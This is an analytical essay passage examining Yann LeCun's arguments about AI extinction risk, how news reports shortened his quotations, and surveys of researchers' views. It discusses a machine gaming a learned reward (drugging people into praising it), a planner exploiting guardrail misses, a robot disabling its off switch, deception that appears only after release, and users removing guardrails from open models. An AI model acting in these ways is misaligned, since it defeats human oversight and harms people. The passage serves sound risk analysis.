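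Byrnes doubted the friendlier drives would make up for this. The paper does not specify how to build them, so he imagined the obvious method. People would label videos by whether anyone is happy, in pain or praising the robot, and a neural network would learn to give similar scores. A machine might earn an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. He thought some failure of this general kind was pretty likely, and he saw no strong reason to expect the design to prevent it.

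A guardrail can fail because the planner searches for the highest-scoring plan, even if that score is a mistake. LeCun's own formula for compounding errors can illustrate this. Suppose a planner evaluates 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail has an independent 0.5% chance of missing each one. The chance that it catches them all is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Assuming independent errors is no more realistic here than it is for an LLM's tokens, and a missed plan does harm only if the planner also scores it above the alternatives. But a guardrail that looks reliable when tested on one plan at a time may not be reliable against a planner that tries thousands.

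A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would work from the world model's abstract summaries rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the problems but thought it could make labeling harder, since people would have to judge summaries they could not read. He also saw some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but the simplest versions would stop the machine from learning or inventing anything new.

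Byrnes granted that a brain-like machine can probably be kind, since kind people exist, but he wanted researchers to find out how to make it kind before they built the rest of it. LeCun does not appear to have answered him directly. He argued more generally in the MIT slides that engineers would solve alignment (making a machine's goals match what people want) by trial and error in closed test environments. He added that people already know how to write objectives for powerful entities through "law making."

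The comparison with law is less reassuring than it sounds because lawmakers expect loopholes and amend the law when companies find them, whereas LeCun wrote in the 2022 paper that the intrinsic cost must be immutable. He wanted it closed even to "external modifications" so that the machine can't drift toward bad behavior. In 2019, however, he had said that machines would be easier to govern than people because engineers could directly modify their objectives. Making the intrinsic cost immutable protects it from tampering but also prevents engineers from repairing it if it is flawed. Designers could presumably replace it in the next version of the machine, as long as the current version didn't stop them.

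Bengio would avoid the problem by building AI without goals. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without acting on it, which could also monitor other systems. LeCun rejected this in the February 2026 post, writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. Their positions are closer than they appear, because a machine that only predicts is much like LeCun's world model without the cost module and the actor. Bengio wants to stop roughly there, whereas LeCun thinks engineers make the machine safe by adding the right objectives.

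### Whether AI can become safe as aircraft did

LeCun often compares AI with aviation. He told Russell in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, but engineers fixed these faults. He has since said that careful engineering and regulation could reduce the risk from AI to roughly that of flying, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He expects AI to progress gradually, matching the intelligence of cats and dogs before that of people, so engineers would have many chances to find mistakes while the machines were still weak.

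Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and change the next aircraft. The comparison holds for most AI failures but not for extinction, because no one would be left to investigate. Trial and error can help prevent extinction only if smaller accidents reveal the same fault first. In the 2019 thread, Bengio worried that they might not. He wrote that as machines and organizations become more powerful, they get better at exploiting flaws in their objectives and each flaw does more damage, so people have less warning and less time to react.

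Earlier in the thread, Bengio had said that a future AI might foil people's attempts to give it safe objectives. LeCun answered that if people can build a machine that clever, they can build an equally clever one to set its objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio, who had helped develop the method, replied that such judges tend to be biased and that training against a fixed one does not work. His objection also applies to LeCun's later design, in which an immutable guardrail acts as a fixed judge.

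Testing in a closed environment shows only how a machine behaves when it can do no harm. A machine capable of deception, one of the dangers Bengio raised in his 2025 talk, might behave differently after its release.

The argument from gradual progress also depends on how much time there is. At MIT, LeCun expected human-level AI in "years to decades". Digital Watch reported a later estimate of five to ten years, probably with a new kind of system. Five years would be very little time for the kind of trial and error that made flying safe. At a summit in India in February 2026, he was more cautious about superintelligence, saying "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

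### Open models and misuse

LeCun expects people to rely on AI assistants for nearly everything they do online. He told the MIT audience that it would therefore be "too dangerous" for a few companies to control the underlying models, and that the models must be open. This position suited Meta, his employer at the time, but he made a related argument after leaving. He told Manyika that human-level AI is still a scientific problem, that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas, and that those who keep their work secret slow themselves down.

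Bengio shares the fear of concentrated power, and wrote in 2019 that no person, company or AI should have too much of it. But he also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single human would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, which he said was a worry even without superintelligence. Globethics' *Safety vs Innovation?* lists the open release of powerful models among his concerns. Open release takes power away from a few companies, but it also increases the number of people who could release a dangerous AI.

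In his brakes argument, LeCun assumes that nobody would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. Richard Mallah, another participant in the Facebook thread, answered that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. A company that expects a rival to release first may knowingly accept weaker safeguards.

LeCun's plan for controllable machines also fits poorly with his support for open models. Someone who downloads an objective-driven system could edit the code and set a supposedly immutable guardrail's weight to zero, and the coffee robot would go back to the short route. This could even be easier than with an LLM, because the safety rules would be in a separate, labeled module.

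LeCun argues that people defending against deliberate misuse will have better AI than the attackers. He told the MIT audience that a bad actor's AI "will be inferior to the Good Guys' AI police". In 2019 he had argued that a machine built solely to stop a rogue AI would always beat it, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. This is plausible when the defender knows what to expect and can respond in time. But in the same list of replies, LeCun pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent, to show that a superintelligent machine would still be vulnerable. By the same reasoning, an attacker's AI could do great harm without being smarter than the police's.

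## What news quotations kept and dropped of that argument

Short news stories mostly presented LeCun's argument in single lines, three of which were widely quoted: "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it", the comparison of AI with a house cat, and "complete B.S." The first line stands for his claim that safety will come through gradual engineering. The cat comparison stands for his claim that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. The meaning of "complete B.S." depends on the question LeCun was answering.

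### "You just don't build it"

LeCun gave the BBC this line at Meta's Paris event in June 2023, along with his points about rat-level AI, the off switch and turbojets. He also told Kahn that people "are not stupid enough" to give "infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (closed test environments). Together these remarks reasonably summarize his fourth claim, that developers test weak versions, find the faults and stop if they can't fix them.

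TechSpot kept the rat, the off switch and the turbojet, while Digital Trends kept only the off switch. BOOM's *‘Preposterously Ridiculous’* put the line about not building unsafe AI right after his statement that computers would outsmart people many years from now, which makes it sound like a plan for superintelligence with no steps in between. NDTV printed the real quotation but first paraphrased it as advice to anyone who feels that AI is unsafe. Madhyamam's *AI not a threat to humanity, fears preposterously ridiculous* made the same change and garbled the grammar, saying that such people "should not simply build it". LeCun was talking about developers who discover a fault, not worried members of the public.

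Even the fuller quotations left out the assumptions behind LeCun's line. It assumes that developers will notice the danger in time, which Bengio doubted in the 2019 Facebook debate, and that they will then be willing to stop, which Mallah doubted. The off switch doesn't answer Russell either, because his example was a robot with a reason to disable the switch. That June, Kahn, Taylor, NDTV, TechSpot and Digital Trends all reported LeCun's confidence. None of them explained why a machine might resist being switched off, so his answer looked stronger in print than it had in the debate with Russell.

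### The Wall Street Journal profile

On 11 October 2024, three days after Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, The Wall Street Journal published a profile of LeCun by its technology columnist Christopher Mims, headlined "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat". The profile called him the AI boom's "best-credentialed skeptic". It was mainly about his doubts that AI is very intelligent, and less about extinction.

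Mims asked whether people should fear that AIs will "soon grow so powerful that they pose a hazard to us". LeCun answered, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat* (2024) reproduced the exchange, along with much of what followed. LeCun described how important AI had become to Meta, from translation to content moderation, but he thought today's systems were not intelligent in any meaningful sense. He also thought many people in the field, especially at start-ups, were extrapolating from recent progress in ridiculous ways. Mims pointed out that if LeCun was right, this was bad news for those start-ups and for the technology giants spending tens of billions of dollars on the same bet.

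The profile did give reasons for the cat comparison. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, a persistent memory and some ability to reason, and it can plan. LeCun thought the leading AI models, including Meta's, had none of these abilities. He had listed the same four on the Lex Fridman Podcast seven months earlier, but there he allowed that LLMs might manage them "in a very primitive way".

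Readers who have the list can dispute its entries. Reasoning was already a doubtful one after AlphaProof's success with Mathematical Olympiad problems that summer. Quoted alone, "dumber than a cat" is a ranking of intelligence, and it seems absurd to anyone who has watched a chatbot write a computer program. LeCun doesn't believe in such rankings. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills that can't be measured with a single number, and that orangutans are smarter than humans in some ways.

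LeCun's cat comparison had a clearer purpose in his own statements about extinction, where he used it to argue about when safety research becomes useful. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design that could rival a cat "in terms of learning capabilities", as Business Insider reported. In May 2024, a departing OpenAI researcher wrote about the need to learn to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that nobody yet had even "a hint of a design" for anything that could outsmart a house cat, and that this had to come first. Byrnes disagrees and wants the safety research to come before the machine, but the headline version of the comparison omits the claim about timing that he disputes.

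The comparison also doesn't show how long the gap will last. Mind Matters quoted the Journal's report that Sam Altman and Elon Musk expected AI to surpass people within years, but gave no date from LeCun. He had told Fridman that getting all the parts of a human-level system to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

### What each repetition lost

TechSpot's retelling of the profile dropped the word "soon" from the question LeCun was answering, which became whether AI "will become smart enough to pose a threat to humanity". This made him seem to dismiss the danger for all time, when he had dismissed it for the near future. TechSpot made up for this further down, where it listed the four missing abilities and explained that LeCun was not against the idea of human-level AI but thought that bigger LLMs would not produce it. The article uses the word "never" only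 about LLMs.

80 Level dropped much more of the argument. It reported that LeCun had described "people's concerns about artificial intelligence" as "complete BS", and it gave the cat comparison without the reasons. It then criticized him for imagining that people worry about something like *The Terminator*, saying that most worry about their jobs or about selling their artwork. But LeCun was answering Mims's question about powerful AI becoming a hazard, which 80 Level had widened to concerns about AI in general.

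Fudzilla's *A.I. is dumber than a cat, claims Meta man* (2024) opened with the broadest paraphrase, that "humanity has nothing to fear from A.I." But it kept the four abilities and reprinted LeCun's reply to the OpenAI researcher, so anyone who read past the opening could learn more of his reasoning there than at 80 Level.

Not everyone who quoted the profile repeated the insult. Clark's (2024) blog post *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, which has the same title as the profile, left out "complete B.S." and quoted LeCun's explanation of why chatbots seem smart. LeCun told the Journal that people are used to thinking that anyone who can handle language must be intelligent, but "you can manipulate language and not be smart". Clark wanted advice on how to use chatbots, and the explanation was more useful for that than the insult.

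### "Never", and the missing design

A report can make LeCun look more dismissive than he is by turning "not with current systems" into "never", or by leaving out his plan for making later systems safe. The table shows whether each of ten short reports did either. Each report repeats remarks from the Paris event, the Financial Times interview or the Wall Street Journal profile.

| Report | Occasion | Reports that he expects, or allows for, AI smarter than people | Mentions a design meant to make AI safe |
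|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, June 2023 | Paris | Yes | In part: a new kind of model as a first step |
| Taylor, June 2023 | Paris | Yes | No |
| NDTV, June 2023 | Paris | Yes | No |
| TechSpot, June 2023 | Paris | Yes | No |
| Digital Trends, June 2023 | Paris | Yes | No |
| Business Insider, October 2023 | Financial Times | Yes | In part: "moral character" |
| The Decoder, October 2023 | Financial Times | Yes | In part: "moral character" and a list of modules |
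| TechSpot, October 2024 | Wall Street Journal | Yes | No |
| 80 Level, October 2024 | Wall Street Journal | No | No |
| Mind Matters, October 2024 | Wall Street Journal | Yes | No |

The crude form of the first distortion, in which LeCun seems to think that machines will never surpass people, is rare. Only 80 Level's report allowed that reading. The Decoder erred in the other direction by writing that he found it preposterous that "today's AI" could annihilate humanity, although the Financial Times reported that he applied the word to AI in general.

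A subtler version of this mistake is more common, and it is easy to make because LeCun has two separate reasons not to worry. He thinks that current systems are too weak to be dangerous and that engineers can make future systems safe. His comparison of AI to a cat supports only the first reason, so a report that keeps the comparison but drops the word "soon" uses evidence about today's chatbots to support a conclusion about all future machines. His view of future systems also depends on good engineering. He told TIME in 2024 that there are "millions of ways to build AI that would be bad", and that what matters is whether there is a way to get it right.

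The second distortion is much more common. Seven of the ten reports mention no design for safety, and the other three mention one without explaining it. Business Insider reported that developers could encode AI with "moral character" to stop it from going rogue, which sounds more like a hope than an engineering plan. The Decoder added a comparison with laws and named the six modules of LeCun's 2022 architecture, including "cost", but did not explain that the safety rules would go in the cost module.

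Ten reports from three occasions are a small sample, and anything left out of the original interview would be missing from every retelling. LeCun may also not have brought up his design each time, though he was talking about it elsewhere. A week after the profile appeared, more than a thousand people came to hear him at Columbia University (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). The lecture's subtitle described AI systems that are "steerable and safe".

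### "Maternal instincts" in August 2025

LeCun's design reached the news in August 2025 because of Hinton. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said that trying to keep people dominant over much smarter machines would not work, because the machines would have "all sorts of ways to get around that". He wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" instead. The only example he could find of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby.

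LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of objective-driven AI. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails. Many simple rules would come below them, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these built-in objectives to the instincts evolution gave animals, including parental instincts, and noted that people also look after helpless creatures of other species as a side effect.

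The press reported this as agreement. midian182's TechSpot story, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, described both men as issuing a warning, but the LinkedIn post, as quoted in the story, contained a proposal and no warning. Telecomlive's *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with ‘Godfather of AI’* (2025) reported that LeCun "fully agreed" with Hinton, and it attributed the combination of "empathy and submission" to Hinton.

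LeCun called for AI that submits to people, but Hinton had said that approach would fail. The two agree that designers should build concern for people into AI from the start. They disagree on whether people can keep a much smarter machine obedient, which is a large part of the argument about extinction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* printed Hinton's rejection of permanent subservience and LeCun's call for it a few paragraphs apart, without pointing out the conflict. Two years earlier, reporters had relied on LeCun to disagree with Hinton, but now they reported that the two agreed.

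The Decoder explained the design most fully. It said that the system could act only to achieve specific goals, within strict guardrails, and it printed the kitchen-knife rule. Neither The Decoder nor midian182 explained that the machine would predict the result of each possible plan and score that result against its guardrails. Without that explanation, a reader would probably picture a list of forbidden acts. The reader could then see one weakness, that nobody can list every way to hurt someone, but would miss the danger of a wrong prediction. Readers also had no way to judge how engineers would turn "empathy" into a number, which was Byrnes's main objection.

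### Slogans of his own making

LeCun is partly responsible for how reporters quote him. He offered the phrase "complete B.S." himself, with an apology for his French, and no editor had cut it down from a longer argument. He also posted the house cat comparison on social media, unprompted by a journalist. When Fridman teased him about his "spicy" tweets, LeCun answered, half joking, that he imagines the reaction he wants and then works out "how to say it so that it causes that reaction", which is a fair description of writing a line to be repeated.

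LeCun gave fuller answers when interviewers asked for them. In a 2023 interview, TIME asked why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world. He described guardrails that a system would be unable to violate, and said he disagreed with Hinton, who he thinks overrates LLMs and wrongly expects any more intelligent entity to want control. After his turbojet analogy, TIME raised a serious objection in an editor's note, pointing out that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers.

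The 2024 interview went further because the interviewer, Billy Perrigo, kept objecting. LeCun said that the smartest people don't want to dominate others. Perrigo replied that people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power, and asked what would happen if one of them programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun said that good AI would defeat it, as police and armies defeat criminals. Perrigo pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which would not exist in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that people in the United States can buy guns anywhere, and Perrigo asked whether that was going well.

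The interview printed enough of LeCun's arithmetic for readers to check it. His comparison of a child's vision with an LLM's training text starts from 16,000 waking hours, but the printed calculation uses 60,000. That would give the child more than 200 times as much data as the LLM, not the 50 times he claimed. Using 16,000 gives roughly 50, so either he misspoke or TIME misheard him.

WIRED's Steven Levy also asked LeCun in 2023 about the damage an all-powerful AI could do. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* kept his point about guardrails, reporting that he said AIs are built with them. The present tense could easily make readers think of ChatGPT, but LeCun considers current LLMs uncontrollable and was proposing something to replace them.

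He made his most useful concession in the Fridman interview, which lasted almost three hours. He said there is no "silver bullet" for designing guardrails and no mathematical proof that the system can be safe. Some guardrails would turn out to be wrong, the system would do something unexpected, and engineers would correct it. This limits what he told TIME, because even a machine that is certain to obey its guardrails may have the wrong ones. He then called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone, the point Russell and Bengio dispute. None of the ten short reports contains his concession about guardrails.

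Even people who had the full text cut the part about safety. Perrigo reprinted the most combative part of the TIME interview in his newsletter but stopped just before the paragraph in which LeCun described the "long, arduous process" of building systems with guardrails. TIME gave LeCun an award that week, and its short profile of him for the award quoted "preposterous" and his remark about a "ravenous Twitter mob" in a single sentence that gave no reason for his view.

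### Bojić's study of six long interviews

The closest thing to a systematic test of the longer format is Bojić's *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (2025), which analyzed two long interviews with each of the three laureates, including Fridman's with LeCun. Bojić read the transcripts repeatedly, sorted passages under 48 codes, and grouped the codes into seven themes. Hinton's interviews contained 28 passages on existential and long-term risk. LeCun's contained five, and he did not endorse the danger of extinction in any of them.

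Those five passages included more of the argument than most of the short reports did. Bojić found LeCun accepting that machines will become smarter than people, arguing that a drive to dominate appears only if engineers build it in, and treating alignment as an engineering problem. The interviews also included his worry that a few companies will control what everyone reads, and his expectation that people's own AI assistants will protect them from hostile ones. He predicted "a bright future for humanity if we do this right", but headlines tend to leave out the condition "if we do this right".

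Long interviews can also show that someone has changed their mind. In 2024, Bengio estimated that the danger might arrive in 5 to 20 years, and in 2025 he shortened that to 2 to 10 years. LeCun's position hardly changed between March and December 2024, though he played down existential risk a little more in the later interview.

Bojić coded the passages alone, so we don't know whether another reader would have sorted them the same way. The difference between 28 and five may partly reflect what the interviewers chose to ask. The study covers long interviews but no short news stories, so it doesn't measure how much of the difference is due to length. The question and the reporter's interest probably matter too. Kahn's newsletter and The Decoder's article were fairly short, yet they kept some of LeCun's design, while Mims wrote a full profile but was mainly interested in whether AI is intelligent.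 Bojić's own results leave out LeCun's admission that nobody can prove a guardrail safe.

### Whether Hinton and Bengio lost as much

News stories about LeCun usually cut more of Hinton's and Bengio's arguments than of his. Taylor included LeCun's points about the off switch, the turbojet and a long timescale, but reduced Hinton's view to a "nightmare scenario" and Bengio's to feeling "lost". Digital Trends quoted Hinton only as saying that the end of humanity was "not inconceivable". It reported Bengio's view slightly more fully, saying he thought today's systems posed no such risk but was too uncertain about the next few years. Neither article included Hinton's reason for worry, that power would be useful to a machine with almost any task, or hinted at the "magnificent" benefits he described in one of the interviews Bojić studied.

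When Hinton was the main speaker, reporters instead kept more of his argument than of LeCun's. In August 2025 midian182 printed his reasoning about mothers and babies, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that AI would eventually become power-hungry enough to threaten people. The Guardian's December 2024 story likewise gave odds and a time frame for Hinton but neither for LeCun. Reporters seem to cut the arguments of whoever they include for contrast, and since 2023 that has often been LeCun.

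Hinton's catchphrases also keep more of their meaning in short quotations. TechCentral.ie (2026) credited him with a talent for describing alarming futures in simple, memorable language, and quoted his line that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". The line sounds odd, but it contains a proposal. A reporter with room for only a few words from each man can print "maternal instincts" and give readers Hinton's remedy. LeCun's remedy has a similarly short name, "objective-driven AI", but readers need an explanation to understand it, which they don't need for his phrase "complete B.S."

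## What researchers believe and how readers respond to divided experts

Surveys show that AI researchers are divided over the risk of human extinction. The median respondent gives extinction or a comparable disaster a small but real chance, and few name it as their greatest worry. An article that sets Hinton and Bengio against LeCun instead gives the impression that about two-thirds of experts fear extinction and one-third do not. On a separate question, most of those surveyed share LeCun's doubt that today's methods can reach human-level AI.

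### Three prizewinners are not a sample

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not a representative sample of AI researchers, because the ACM gave them the Turing Award for succeeding with an idea that most of their colleagues had rejected. They are also not independent of each other, since LeCun trained under Hinton and worked alongside Bengio.

Even three researchers chosen at random would show very little about opinion across the field. If half of all researchers feared extinction, the chance that exactly two of the three would fear it is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5, or 37.5%. If 80% feared it, the chance is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. A two-to-one split is therefore about as likely in an evenly divided field as in one where 80% are worried.

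### How likely researchers think extinction is

The most widely quoted figure, a 5% chance, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version of the results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had written to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered payment, and heard from 2,778, or 15%. Every respondent answered a general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and then one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

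| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

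The answers are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the outcome in the second row can't be more likely than the one in the first, yet its median was higher. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording or the chance make-up of the groups evidently affected the results. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a much larger effect in an earlier survey on existential risk, where a change of wording moved the respondents' estimate by a factor of 750,000.

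The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study that covered only the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events).

LeCun puts the risk below 0.01% and has described it as less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. The survey median of 5% is at least 500 times higher. Hinton's 10% to 20% is only two to four times the median, so by ratio LeCun is much further from the typical respondent. In percentage points, though, LeCun's figure and Hinton's lower one are about equally far from the median. Ratios seem the better guide, because a 5% chance of everyone dying would justify a very large effort to prevent it, and a 0.01% chance would justify much less.

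Some other answers in the survey were closer to LeCun's views. Of 671 respondents, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents also rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043, and the median respondent gave only one, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. That fits his view that machines will not naturally want to dominate. But 54% said Russell's warning about machines that do exactly what people ask for, and not what they want, described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

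Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased toward alarm, and other researchers have objected that AI Impacts has a special interest in existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers part of this criticism well. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so people already deeply worried about AI can't have produced that result. These points don't show what the 85% of invited researchers who didn't take part think.

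The figures are also three years old. In October 2025, AI Impacts wrote that the results of a 2024 round were "coming soon". But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models the same question, still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

### What worries them most

A newer and larger survey appears to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

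The University College London team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analyzed responses from 4,260 of them, or about 4.3%. The 7.6% response rate it reports counts everyone who started the survey. The team accepts that the respondents whose answers it analyzed are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

The two surveys are compatible because they asked different things. Someone can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam, the team member who coded most of the answers, titled an article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and replied in the headline that "our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support that conclusion, because it let people name only one worry and no worry got more than 11%. Karanam adds that the 3% figure leaves out a further group who wrote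 about controlling advanced AI. That category got 4.0%, nearly as much as bias or hype got.

The survey is better evidence against the way newspapers allot space. The London researchers complained that the field's range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). LeCun is one of those voices, though many respondents shared some of his opinions. Most wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and 87% thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks.

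O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, which sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 40.9%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were skeptical. An article that quotes only one frightened pioneer and one scornful one leaves out the most common view.

### Whether current methods can reach human-level AI

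LeCun is also well known for his doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about AGI in a survey for its report on the future of the field. Newspapers reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

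AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics and about a fifth students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% therefore probably describes only the people who chose the AGI questions, although TechSpot implied that it described all 475.

LeCun is in the majority on this question, but his colleagues may not share his reasons. The survey asked about all current approaches, though The Decoder's headline mentioned only language models. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. LeCun's proposed replacement for LLMs relies on neural networks that learn, so many who agree with him about scaling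 might reject it.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a major machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least half of the respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned but did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI. Researchers can therefore doubt LLMs without sharing LeCun's view of the danger.

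Field's respondents were more divided about that danger. They split as follows on statements close to things LeCun has said:

- 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI.
- 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.
- 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".
- 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which LeCun denies.

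The sample is small, and about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also attended. Field found that the least worried people were also the least familiar with safety concepts. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's position, because he argued about instrumental convergence at length with Russell in 2019.

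News reports often merge the question of scaling with the question of extinction risk, as some retellings of the Wall Street Journal profile did. A reader who knew that three-quarters of researchers shared LeCun's doubts about scaling could easily assume that three-quarters also shared his confidence that AI won't cause extinction.

Agreement about scaling doesn't prove LeCun right either, because experts have been poor at predicting AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one batch of these problems soon after the survey closed.

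### Whether to defer to the pioneers

A reader might still give the views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun more weight than those of thousands of less distinguished researchers. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a blog post prompted by a friend who changed his mind after hearing Hinton, considers how far that is sensible. All three have worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years. They also backed the method when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, so they have a record of being right against majority opinion.

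The post then gives reasons to put less weight on the pioneers' views. People who build today's largest models know the details better. The pioneers chose neural networks partly because the networks resembled the brain, which may not be why they work, so the choice is less impressive as a prediction. Like almost everyone else, the pioneers also failed to foresee how fast recent progress would be. The post concludes that their views deserve more weight than most other sources, but that no individual's views deserve much weight on this subject.

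That seems about right, though it may still be too generous to their record. Many scientists have spent decades on unfashionable ideas, and prizes go to the few whose ideas worked, so it is hard to tell whether the winners had good judgment or luck. One correct prediction about which technique would work is also weak evidence that someone can predict whether societies will control its results.

Deferring to experts gives no clear answer when they disagree this much. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% in 2023. If we take 15% for Hinton and 0.01% for LeCun, the ordinary average of the three estimates is about 12%. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.4%. A reader who trusted all three Turing Award winners equally would still have to choose between those numbers.

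### Paired experts and perceived agreement

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested how readers respond to seeing one expert from each side. The control group saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel favored each position. The other participants saw the same count plus conflicting comments from two of the experts. Everyone then rated how much the experts agreed.

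The comments made it harder for people to tell apart issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they did not, even though both groups saw the numbers. People who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe that there was a consensus, according to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*. This is a problem for "weight of evidence" reporting, which University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* describes as quoting both sides and adding where most experts stand. Koehler measured people's beliefs about the experts, not about the issue itself.

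Koehler's experiment applies only partly to articles that quote Hinton and LeCun. Experts have no overwhelming consensus on extinction risk that readers could miss, so climate change, where 97% of scientists agree about the cause, is a poor comparison. Readers of such an article would be right to conclude that experts disagree. Their more likely mistake would be to think that experts are either alarmed or scornful, which Koehler did not test.

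His result may matter more for the scaling question, where it would work against LeCun. If an article pairs LeCun with the head of an AI company who expects AGI soon, a majority of about three to one on LeCun's side could look like an even split, and readers might think he is more isolated than he is.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the pioneers Bengio and LeCun debated each other before an audience in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", while LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't.

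Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Afterward, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the series awards victory to the side that gains votes, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

A three-point change is small, and because it is a net figure, many more people could have switched in each direction. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from LeCun's reputation, Mitchell's performance or people voting tactically to help their side. Mitchell, his partner, also disagreed with him about a good deal. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, whereas Mitchell didn't expect AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity in the foreseeable future.

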